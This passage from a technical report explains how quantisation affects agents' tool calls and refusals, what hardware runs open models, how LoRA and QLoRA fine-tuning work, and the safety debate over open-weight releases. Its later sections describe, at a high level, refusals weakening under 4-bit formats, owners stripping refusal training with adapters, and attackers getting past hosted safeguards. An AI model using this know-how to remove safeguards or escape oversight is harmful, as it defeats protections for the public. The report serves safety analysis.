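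Quantisation can also change which prompt works best. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) tested how well agents recovered when a tool was temporarily unavailable. With one prompt, the 8-bit version of a Qwen model recovered 50 percentage points less often than the 4-bit version, and with another it recovered 35 points more often. A builder who tests one prompt can't assume the result holds for another.

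Quantisation doesn't always add inconsistency of its own, though. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) changed the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. Small models changed their answers more often at lower precision, but the increase was no larger than their loss of accuracy would predict.

### Tool calls behind an unchanged score

Average scores can hide much of quantisation's effect on agents. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 4 and Qwen models on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser used. It compared ten combinations of model and subject area at 16 and 4 bits, with about 456 runs of each version. None of the final scores changed significantly.

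The largest hidden change was in Gemma 4 31B, acting as technical support for a phone company. Its final score fell from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of these were real tools that only the customer could use, such as the switch for aeroplane mode. The 4-bit version made 1,646 such calls, and only three named a tool the original had never wrongly called. Quantisation made an existing mistake more common, as the account based on margins predicts.

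The final score didn't show this because the benchmark allows an agent up to ten failed calls. The agent recovered from failures equally well at both precisions, so it usually finished the task after a few more attempts. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the scores with a limit of two failed calls, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. In a real program, some wrong calls can't be undone or retried.

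Only two of the ten combinations had significantly more failed calls at 4 bits. One was Qwen 3.5 27B, where the rate rose from 0.26% to 1.21%. The smaller Qwen 3.5 9B showed no significant increase, so size did not predict which models would get worse. The original model's failure rate was a better predictor, though one Gemma model with a high initial rate hardly changed. The 8-bit versions showed no significant increase in the phone-company tests.

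Code around the model removed most of the problem. After each failed call, the researchers' program gave Gemma the list of available tools and prompted it to work out what had gone wrong. The 4-bit version then made only 82 calls to tools it didn't have, and its final score rose to 71.3%, higher than the original's score without this help. A grammar that allowed only the names of available tools would prevent these calls altogether.

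Quantisation can also change how often an agent uses a tool. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested coding agents that could run their code before submitting it. Final accuracy changed little at 4 bits, but Devstral, an open coding model, tried to run its code on 27.0% of problems with AWQ and 21.4% with GPTQ, down from 42.0%. If a program relies on the model to test its own code, the builder may need to make that step compulsory.

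### Refusals

Fine-tuning also teaches models to refuse some requests, and quantisation can weaken this behaviour without lowering general quality. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the measured quality of ordinary replies held steady or improved, so a builder who checked only quality would probably have approved all nine.

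Seven of the nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ. The smallest Llama model lost more than 60 points with each method, the 3-billion-parameter Llama lost 21 to 23, and Mistral 7B lost 12 to 16. The llama.cpp formats did much better at 4 bits. When a language model judged the replies, Q4_K_M changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points, while AWQ changed it by as much as 57 and GPTQ by as much as 51.

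Kadadekar tried four kinds of measurement inside the models, but none could identify the dangerous combinations. The direction in the network's activity that researchers associate with refusal stayed almost the same even where refusals fell sharply. The study tested only small models and single requests in English, so it can't show what happens in larger models or long conversations.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them, and cites work in which moderate 4-bit quantisation preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Stronger refusals can also cause problems, because a program fails if the model declines a harmless step. Truthfulness seems to be largely unchanged in some models. In Kurt's tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.8% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and its 4-bit versions scored between 52.7% and 55.0%.

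Refusals can flip in both directions too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantised each model's stored record of the text it is working on, instead of its weights. At 4 bits, Mistral 7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests fell from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model answered about 23 of the 114 requests it had refused before and refused about 16 that it had answered. Gemma 2 9B's refusals barely changed at 4 bits. At 2 bits, both models stopped refusing most of the requests they had originally refused.

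### The same model on different hosts

People without the hardware for a large open model can rent access from a hosting company. The company may have quantised the model or set it up differently, and malformed tool calls are often the first sign. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to many hosts of its Kimi models and measures how often the resulting tool calls fit the required schema. The table gives some results from 15 November 2025. vLLM and SGLang are open programs for running models, and the other rows are companies.

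| Host or program | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.91% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.46% |
| SGLang | 73.13% | 95.52% |
| vLLM | 76.00% | 87.22% |
| Together | 71.96% | 84.63% |

If tool calls failed independently and the program didn't retry them, only about 19% of runs with ten calls to Kimi K2 Thinking on Together would have no malformed calls.

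Moonshot also checks whether a host's version decides to call a tool on the same requests as its own. It combines two shares: how many of the host's tool calls Moonshot's version also made (precision), and how many of Moonshot's the host's version made (recall). The score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When Moonshot ran Kimi K2 Thinking again on its own service, it scored only about 76% on average because sampling is random, so the company accepts any host that scores above 73%. A host can format tool calls correctly and still behave differently from Moonshot's service. For Kimi K2 0905, where the threshold is 80%, every tool call from the host Groq had a valid format, but Groq scored only 69.52%.

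These differences do not measure the effect of quantisation. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd results in user reports to wrong sampling settings. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer tried to match Moonshot's results by debugging how vLLM handled the same model. Moonshot advises hosts to update their software, correct the labels on earlier tool calls and use a grammar to enforce the schema. It also tests hosts on competition mathematics, because long answers can reveal damage from quantisation that short tests miss.

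### Testing a 4-bit replacement

A builder can check a 4-bit version before using it in place of the original:

1. Save several hundred calls from the program's real work, with a way to score each result. Include the longest inputs and every language the program handles. Add some requests the model should refuse and some similar but harmless ones.
2. Run the original twice on these calls with the same settings, and count the results that change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes research that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the model or changing the software or batch.
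3. Run the 4-bit version with the same prompts and settings. Count separately the results that became wrong and those that became right.
4. Run the whole program several times with each version. Record malformed calls, wrong tool names and retries as well as the final result, and allow no more failed calls than the program could tolerate in use.
5. If the 4-bit version does worse, try another format, a grammar or a revised prompt, and repeat the test on calls that played no part in the changes.

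The third step compares b, the number of results that became wrong, with c, the number that became right. If the two versions are equally good, b − c will usually be smaller than about 2√(b + c). For example, if b is 30 and c is 10, the difference of 20 exceeds the limit of about 12.6, so the 4-bit version is probably worse. In Jang's phone-company test, Gemma did worse on 33 tasks and better on 26. That difference of 7 is well below the limit of about 15, so the builder also needs the failed calls from step 4.

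A few hundred test calls can't show that a model is reliable enough for a long program. To succeed 95% of the time, a 100-call program needs a failure rate of no more than about 0.05% per call. If 300 independent calls produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 calls without a failure.

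## Who can run and fine-tune an open model

To run an open model usefully, a person needs a machine they can afford that can hold the model in memory and generate replies fast enough for the job. An 8-billion-parameter model quantised to 4 bits fits in memory on almost any recent laptop, but its speed depends on more than its size.

### Estimating speed

To generate a token, a computer has to read every weight that the model uses for that token. The arithmetic takes much less time. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. A laptop that can do 10 trillion operations a second finishes them in under 2 milliseconds. But if its memory delivers 100 GB a second, reading 4.5 GB of weights takes 45 milliseconds. The upper limit on speed is therefore roughly:

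tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Here the limit is about 22 tokens a second. A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active weights reads only 1.7 GB per token at 4.5 bits per weight, so its limit is about 59 tokens a second. All its weights still have to be in memory, because the next token may use different experts. Real speeds are lower than these limits.

Twenty-two tokens a second is faster than most people read, but it can be slow for a program, which may generate far more text than anyone reads. If a program makes 100 calls in sequence and each reply has 500 tokens, the replies take at least 38 minutes at 22 tokens a second and 14 minutes at 59. Replies take much longer when the model writes out its reasoning, which lengthened Qwen3.5 27B's replies from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000 in Xu and colleagues' tests. On the same laptop, that model could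 write at most 6.6 tokens a second, so a reply would take nearly two minutes without reasoning and more than 12 with it.

Calls that don't depend on each other can run together. The computer reads a weight once and uses it for every reply in progress, so the five calls in a vote may take little longer than one. This saves less time with a mixture-of-experts model, because different replies use different experts. Hosting companies run requests from many customers together in the same way, which helps them sell tokens more cheaply than most people could produce them at home.

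### Long inputs

A model also stores a set of numbers for each token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. Engineers call this record the key-value cache. In the standard design, its size is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, which are parallel parts of the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Each head stores a key and a value for every token, each 128 numbers long. At 16 bits per number, the keys and values take up 131,072 bytes per token across all layers. A 10,000-token prompt therefore needs 1.3 GB of memory, and a 128,000-token prompt needs about 17 GB, almost four times as much as the model's 4-bit weights.

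The computer also has to read this record for every new token. With 128,000 tokens in the prompt, the laptop's limit falls from 22 tokens a second to under 5. Many newer models store less per token. Software can also quantise the record, though doing so can change a model's behaviour too.

Processing the prompt also takes time. Arithmetic speed is usually the limit here, because the computer processes many tokens each time it reads the weights. With an 8-billion-parameter model, our example laptop needs at least 16 seconds to process a 10,000-token prompt, or about 27 minutes for a hundred such prompts. If the prompts begin with the same text, as with URIAL's fixed prompt, the computer could save some of that time by reusing its work on that text.

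Short, self-contained calls like those in Schlag's program therefore suit modest hardware much better than an agent's growing prompt.

### From servers to laptops in March 2023

In July 2022 a research collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3. Its 176 billion parameters take up 352 GB at 16 bits each. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, wrote that models of this size usually needed several A100-class processors, which cost $8,000 or more each. Holding BLOOM's weights would require at least five 80 GB A100s, or at least $40,000 of hardware at that price. Renting a suitable server cost about $10 an hour.

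Meta's LLaMA models, released in February 2023, were much smaller than GPT-3, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Researchers had to accept strict terms to get the weights, but within days somebody posted an unofficial download link.

Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp on 10 March, with the stated goal of running LLaMA at 4 bits on a MacBook. Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter model on a laptop that night and the 13-billion-parameter one the next morning. The larger model's file took just under 8 GB. Most of the memory saving relative to GPT-3 came from Meta's model having fewer parameters. At 16 bits, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take 350 GB and 13 billion take 26 GB, which quantisation then cuts by a further factor of about three.

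By 12 March Artem Andreenko had the 7-billion-parameter model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with 4 GB of memory. It took about 10 seconds per token, so a 200-token reply would have taken more than half an hour, which is far too slow for most programs. Willison (2023) records in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that a Pixel 6 phone needed 26 seconds per token on 13 March, and that a day later somebody reported one second per token on an older Pixel 5.

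These were all base models. Meta advised writing prompts so that the answer would be the natural continuation, which Willison called "an enormous usability problem."

### Hardware in late 2026

People can now choose from many small open models that developers have already fine-tuned. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks them on an index of general capability. Nanbeige4.3-33B leads with 306 points, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B with 303. K2 Horizon 7B scores 263, beating the 254 of Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has over four times as many parameters.

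The investor Tunguz reported that Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, a leading model from 2024. That comparison is based on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, so it doesn't show that the two models are equal in general.

The table applies the speed formula to models that suit each kind of machine. It assumes 4.5 bits per weight, except for Mistral Large 4, which uses the size of an actual 4-bit file. The bandwidths are round numbers for each class of machine, and the prices are rough. In a name such as "35B A3B", the second number gives the active parameters in billions.

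| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Model | Size of weights | Speed limit (tokens per second) | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 12 GB | 60 GB/s | Gemma 4 E4B | at least 2.3 GB | 27 | hundreds of dollars |
| Basic laptop | 16 GB | 100 GB/s | K2 Horizon 7B | 3.9 GB | 25 | about $1,000 |
| Laptop with more memory | 32 GB | 100 GB/s | Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 20 GB | 59 | $1,000 to $3,000 |
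| Computer with an RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB on the card | 1,800 GB/s | Qwen3.8 27B | 15 GB | 118 | under $2,500 for the card in August 2025 |
| Large-memory desktop | 256 GB | 800 GB/s | Qwen3.5 397B A17B | 223 GB | 84 | several thousand dollars or more |
| Server with eight data-centre processors | over 1 TB | 38,000 GB/s in total | Mistral Large 4 | 605 GB | over 1,000 | hundreds of thousands of dollars |

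The formula is least accurate for the server, whose processors spend much of their time exchanging results. The card's price comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Memory prices rose sharply in the months after August 2025, so buyers may now pay considerably more for the machines with a lot of memory.

The cheaper laptop configurations are enough for many programs. The 32 GB laptop runs the mixture-of-experts model more than twice as fast as the basic laptop runs the 7-billion-parameter model, because it reads fewer weights per token. On the graphics card, even a model that uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token can write a 5,000-token reply in under a minute.

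A much larger machine may not help as much as its price suggests. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B a 42 on a different capability index in April. The 122B A10B version also scored 42, and the 397-billion-parameter version scored 45. The largest model did noticeably better than the 27-billion-parameter one on a test that rewards factual knowledge and penalises invented answers, scoring −30 against −42.

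Small models' weakness at recalling facts matters less when a program supplies the facts. Qwen3.5 27B matched the overall score of GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, but GPT-5 scored −10 on the knowledge test. If a program puts relevant documents in the prompt, the model mainly has to read them and follow instructions. Qwen3.5 27B scored 76% on IFBench, which tests whether models can follow unfamiliar constraints. Leading models scored below 50% on that test in mid-2025. Artificial Analysis noted that Qwen3.5 27B can run on a MacBook once quantised.

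The model wrote a lot to reach these scores. It used 98 million tokens to complete the index, while Gemma 4 31B used 39 million and scored 39. The graphics card in the table would take more than nine days to generate 98 million tokens one reply at a time. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B used 25 million tokens and scored 37. People who run their own models may do better with the shorter replies, especially if the program can check the results and retry.

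### A trillion parameters at home

Mistral, a French company, published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Unsloth, which makes software for running and fine-tuning models, puts the memory requirement at 630 GB at 4-bit precision and 1.2 TB at 8-bit in its guide *Mistral Large 4*.

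Even the 4-bit version would need 20 RTX 5090 cards, which would cost up to $50,000 at the August 2025 price, not including the machines to hold them. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) recommends a server with eight processors that have more than 1 TB of memory in total.

A home computer could leave the weights on a solid-state drive and read them as needed, but it would be slow. At 4 bits the active weights take up about 30 GB, and a fast drive reads around 7 GB a second. Reading them all from the drive would take about four seconds per token, or about 35 minutes for a 500-token reply. Keeping some experts in memory would help, though probably not enough for a program that makes many calls to the model.

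Using fewer bits per weight brings the model closer to home use. Unsloth's "1-bit" version, which averages about 1.9 bits per weight, takes 233 GB. It should fit on Apple's 256 GB Mac Studio desktop or on two NVIDIA DGX Spark desktops. With a memory bandwidth of 800 GB a second, it could generate at most about 70 tokens a second, which is plenty for most uses.

The loss of quality is harder to judge. Unsloth measured how often each quantised version's most probable next token matched the original model's, and found 90.6% agreement for the smallest version and 97.8% for the 4-bit one. The smallest version ranks a different token first about once in every 11 tokens, and the 4-bit version about once in every 45. Many of these differences are harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms, but a single wrong token can spoil a file name or a tool call. Unsloth describes the smallest version as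 retaining 91% of "top-1 accuracy", which doesn't mean that it retains 91% of the model's ability. The other 2-bit results in this report suggest that performance on long tasks could fall much further.

Some open models are larger still. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, at 93.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the hosted Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. The 4-bit release of Kimi K3 takes about 1.56 TB, more than two and a half times as much as the 4-bit Mistral Large 4.

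People who can't run these models at home can still avoid the developer's servers. A company can buy or rent a server, and anyone can pay an independent host for access. Independent hosts compete, so a builder who dislikes one can move the same model to another. But an independent host receives the prompts on its own machines, so it can monitor and refuse requests just as a developer can.

### The lag behind the best models

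In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that could run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It counted models with up to about 40 billion parameters. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch warned that developers may tune small models more closely to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

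More recent figures suggest a similar lag. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B A3B, released in February 2026, scored 144.9. Epoch AI reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the record at 144.6 in March 2025, which implies a lag of about 11 months. This is only one model, and its score has a margin of error from 141.0 to 151.4, so the lag could be anywhere from a few months to well over a year. A 4-bit copy on someone's own graphics card might also do slightly worse than the hosted version.

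Open models that need servers are closer to the frontier. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than in Epoch AI's previous measurement, from October 2025. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6 to 7 months for hacking and other cybersecurity skills in October 2026.

A builder can often accept a lag of this size. If a program worked well with a leading hosted model a year ago, a model on one graphics card may now be good enough for it, although a small model with the same average score as the hosted one could be less consistent. A program that needs the best current model has to use one that runs on a server, usually a hosted one.

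The same machine can also become more useful as models improve. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that within roughly 18 months an RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, then one of the largest open models. K2 Horizon 7B's lead over Gemma 4 31B makes such a forecast more plausible, although a small model may keep up on reasoning while falling behind on knowledge.

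The number of people who run models themselves is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says that open models that run on a personal computer are accessible to billions of people. But the lag of a year or less that it reports applies to a computer with an expensive gaming card, and most personal computers have nothing comparable. Download counts don't give the number of users. Automated systems may download the same model thousands of times, some people never run what they download, and one copy on a server can serve a company's whole staff.

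### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning needs much more memory than running a model. In ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning, each weight takes 2 bytes, and the direction in which to change it takes another 2. The usual training algorithm also keeps two running averages of past changes for each weight, at 4 bytes each. The total is 12 bytes per weight, or 780 GB for a model with 65 billion weights, not counting the training text.

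A low-rank adapter avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, such as 16, and α sets how strongly the adapter affects the result. With a rank of 1, every row of the change is a multiple of a single row, so the adapter can make only a very simple change. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but needs more numbers in A and B.

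If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training starts with every number in B set to zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

For Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter of rank 16 on all the main matrices contains about 42 million numbers. At 12 bytes per number, training it takes about 0.5 GB of memory on top of the original weights, whereas training the whole model this way would take 96 GB. The finished adapter file is about 84 MB. A program could keep one copy of the model in memory and switch between several adapters, such as one for writing search queries and another for checking answers.

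### QLoRA

With an ordinary adapter, the frozen weights still take 2 bytes each, or 130 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model. QLoRA, the method for which Dettmers and colleagues designed the NF4 format, stores them in 4 bits:

1. Quantise the original weights to NF4 and freeze them.
2. Run a training example through the model, converting each layer's weights back to 16 bits when the calculation reaches it, and add the adapter's contribution.
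3. Compare the output with the desired reply and work backwards through the frozen weights to find how each number in the adapter should change.
4. Update the adapter only, and repeat with the next example.

Because the adapter trains with the rounded weights in place, it can learn to compensate for some of the rounding error. With the quantised scales described earlier, each weight takes about 4.13 bits, so a 65-billion-parameter model takes up 34 GB. When a long example would exceed the graphics card's memory, the software moves some of the stored training data to the computer's main memory.

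According to figures Clark quoted in *Import AI 331*, QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, little enough to fit on one professional graphics card. Dettmers and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and reported that the method matched 16-bit fine-tuning.

They also used it to turn LLaMA into a chatbot called Guanaco. Human raters compared its replies with those of other models, and the largest Guanaco received an Elo rating of 1,023, compared with 1,176 for GPT-4 and 916 for the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Elo ratings predict how often one player beats another, so raters would be expected to prefer Guanaco to ChatGPT about 65% of the time and to GPT-4 about 29% of the time. As with LIMA, such ratings are weak evidence of whether a model follows strict constraints.

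### What outsiders can fine-tune

Before QLoRA, a Stanford team showed that anyone with access to a server could fine-tune a small model cheaply. According to Willison, the team made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions with replies. At 12 bytes per weight, fine-tuning even this small model takes 84 GB of memory, slightly more than one A100 holds. The team used eight A100s for three hours, which cost less than $100. In early tests by human raters, Alpaca's replies compared well with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

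However, OpenAI's model had written Alpaca's training examples, for about $500. This let Alpaca's makers copy the results of fine-tuning on human feedback that OpenAI had already paid for. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models, which was one reason the team allowed only academic use. A builder can now get training examples from a fine-tuned open model instead, as Vergara-Browne's group did with Olmo 3, if that model's licence allows it.

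With QLoRA, a 27-billion-parameter model's weights take about 14 GB. That leaves 18 GB on an RTX 5090 for the adapter and the training text, so an individual can fine-tune some of the best small models at home if the examples aren't too long. Unsloth's desktop application lets people fine-tune supported models on ordinary computers without much programming. Clark reported that Dettmers and colleagues estimated a phone could train on 3 million tokens overnight while charging. That is about four times as much text as LIMA's training set, though the phone could only train a model small enough to fit in its memory.

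Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model with QLoRA needs a server, because the weights alone would take more than 500 GB. A small company could afford to rent a server for a few hours, but few individuals would do so for a hobby.

The amount of training also limits what outsiders can do. Training a model on checkable constraints, as Pyatkin and colleagues did, would take about eight days on a single data-centre processor and cost $380 at $2 an hour. On the same processor, fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B Instruct would take nine months, and fine-tuning Olmo 3 32B Think would take 13 years. QLoRA saves memory, but the trainer still has to generate and score millions of practice replies. An individual can teach a model a house style, a fixed format or a narrow task, but can't repeat all of a large developer's fine-tuning.

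### Fine-tuning that comes with the download

Most builders don't need to repeat the fine-tuning, because the weights that developers publish usually include it. For example, Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 on its own servers, spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, and then published the improved weights. Over those weeks, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. Anyone who downloads the model gets that improvement without paying for the training.

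The downloaded model has also been trained to refuse some requests. Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests on average, but an owner can try to change this with an adapter.

Open models are therefore a practical option for a builder who needs a heavily fine-tuned model. The builder can run a small one at home or a large one on a rented server, and adjust it for the task.

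Builders still depend on developers to train the next model. A developer can stop publishing weights or publish them under a stricter licence, such as Meta's early terms for LLaMA or Mistral's custom licence. An adapter made by one person is unlikely to keep an old model competitive for long. But the developer can't take back copies already downloaded, so a program that works with today's weights can keep using them.

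## What wider access means for safety

A builder who downloads a model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides, and so can somebody who wants to use it for crime. The argument that wider access makes the public less safe runs as follows:

1. A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice misuse and stop it.
2. A download removes this control, and nobody can reverse it.
3. Quantisation enlarges the group of people who can take advantage of that.
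4. Releasing a capable model therefore adds marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do without it.
5. No available safeguard, law or benefit offsets the added risk.

### What a company controls on its own servers

A request to a hosted model passes several points where the company can step in. The user usually needs an account, which the company can limit or ban. Software can screen the prompt before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. Staff can look for suspicious patterns across many requests. If attackers find a way round the safeguards, the company can change them for every user at once, and as a last resort it can withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes most of these controls in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models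 on Cyber?*

A patient attacker can often get help from a hosted model too, despite its controls. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. That is about a 7% chance per attempt, if each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed.

Hosting a model on a company's machines makes misuse slower and riskier but doesn't prevent it. Failed attempts reach those machines too, so the company may close the attacker's account or fix the weakness, whereas someone with a local copy can try thousands of times without anyone knowing. But even a watchful company knows little about what users do with the answers, since a request to find flaws in a piece of code may come from the code's owner or from a thief.

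### What a download removes

In 2023, people discussing Auto-GPT pointed out that OpenAI could stop a dangerous agent by cutting off its access to GPT-4, because the agent depended on calls to OpenAI's servers. Nobody can stop an agent that runs on a local model this way. The police could seize the machine if they found it, but copies might be running elsewhere. This is true whether the agent's ability to pursue goals comes from its program or from the model's training, because the owner controls both.

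People who hold a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and base models are released without such training. However, a base model is harder to direct, so an attacker, like any other builder, would probably prefer the fine-tuned version.

Owners can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless data can do this, and that some 4-bit versions refuse less often than the originals. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

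A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterwards. Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for casual users, though determined users can get a copy from somebody else. Flaws are also harder to fix in an open model, because each person who has downloaded it decides whether to install a new version, whereas a company can fix a hosted model for everyone at once.

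Copies are also hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the US House select committee on China warn in a joint report that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Independent hosts can still refuse requests. Tse and colleagues regard hosts and download platforms as the main places where oversight can continue. But platforms struggle to enforce a developer's conditions of use because people often upload modified versions without them. This oversight also doesn't extend to models on private machines.

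### Who gains access through quantisation

Well-funded attackers gain little from quantisation, because they could already rent hardware. At $2 per processor-hour, a server with eight data-centre processors costs $16 an hour, which wouldn't deter a criminal gang or a government. The largest open models still need at least one such server after quantisation.

Tse and colleagues divide possible users into four groups: ordinary users who run models with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to a model developer's. Quantisation mainly gives access to more people in the first group. They can't modify a model much themselves, but they can download a modified version if a more skilled group publishes one.

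These new users are individually less skilled than the people who could already run large models, but there are many more of them. *Public Weights?* (2023), a blog post about biological risks, predicted that within a few years anyone with a good graphics card could have a "personal amoral virologist advisor". It argued that if causing mass harm becomes easy enough, some troll or zealot will try it. If one person in ten million would, a group of 100,000 specialists would probably include none, but a billion computer owners would include about 100.

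This argument works only if a model that fits on a home computer can guide a novice through a dangerous project. Small models recall facts poorly and lag behind the best hosted ones. This gives some protection, but only temporarily, because a model on a home graphics card may gain a dangerous ability a year or two after a hosted model does.

Cost seems to be a minor obstacle even for people who use open models through a host instead of on a home computer. AISI estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. For an attacker, then, the main advantage of running a quantised copy at home is secrecy, because no host sees the prompts and no rental company has a payment record.

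Quantisation lets more people run open models, but most of these new users lack the skill and equipment to use the most dangerous models. It raises the risk from lone individuals more than the risk from organised groups.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The marginal risk of an open model depends on what it is compared with. It may add little risk if another open model can already do the same things, even if both are dangerous. Compared with a hosted model of equal ability, it also lets people use that ability unsupervised.

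OpenAI tried to measure the risk before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, and kept those copies private. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They compared the copies with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

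In biology, the trained copy was generally the most capable of the open models, but often by a small margin. On OpenAI's tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. On further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and some 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

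The extra training made little difference in hacking. None of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from the models' general weaknesses as agents, such as using time poorly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches.

OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the trained copies didn't reach this level or the corresponding one for hacking.

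The study is unusually thorough, but Wallace and colleagues gave the other open models no comparable training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They may also have understated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss itself, because better tools or more training data might have produced a more capable copy.

OpenAI also judged its product against a threshold it had set itself. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* objects that such a standard keeps changing and has no outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

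Comparisons between models don't show whether any of them helps people do harm they couldn't do with a search engine and a library. *Public Weights?* discusses an event where participants had one hour to use a modified Llama 2 to find out how to make a pandemic virus. The event had no control group without a language model, so nobody could tell how much the model had contributed. Even a control group would leave out slower alternatives, such as taking a biology class or paying an expert.

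### Government tests of newer models

Open models have improved considerably since gpt-oss, especially at hacking. In July 2026 AISI reported tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 tasks that each required a specific skill, and on simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. On the 70 tasks, both models matched leading hosted models released four to five months earlier. On the networks, GLM-5.2 lagged by up to seven months and V4 Pro did worse. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

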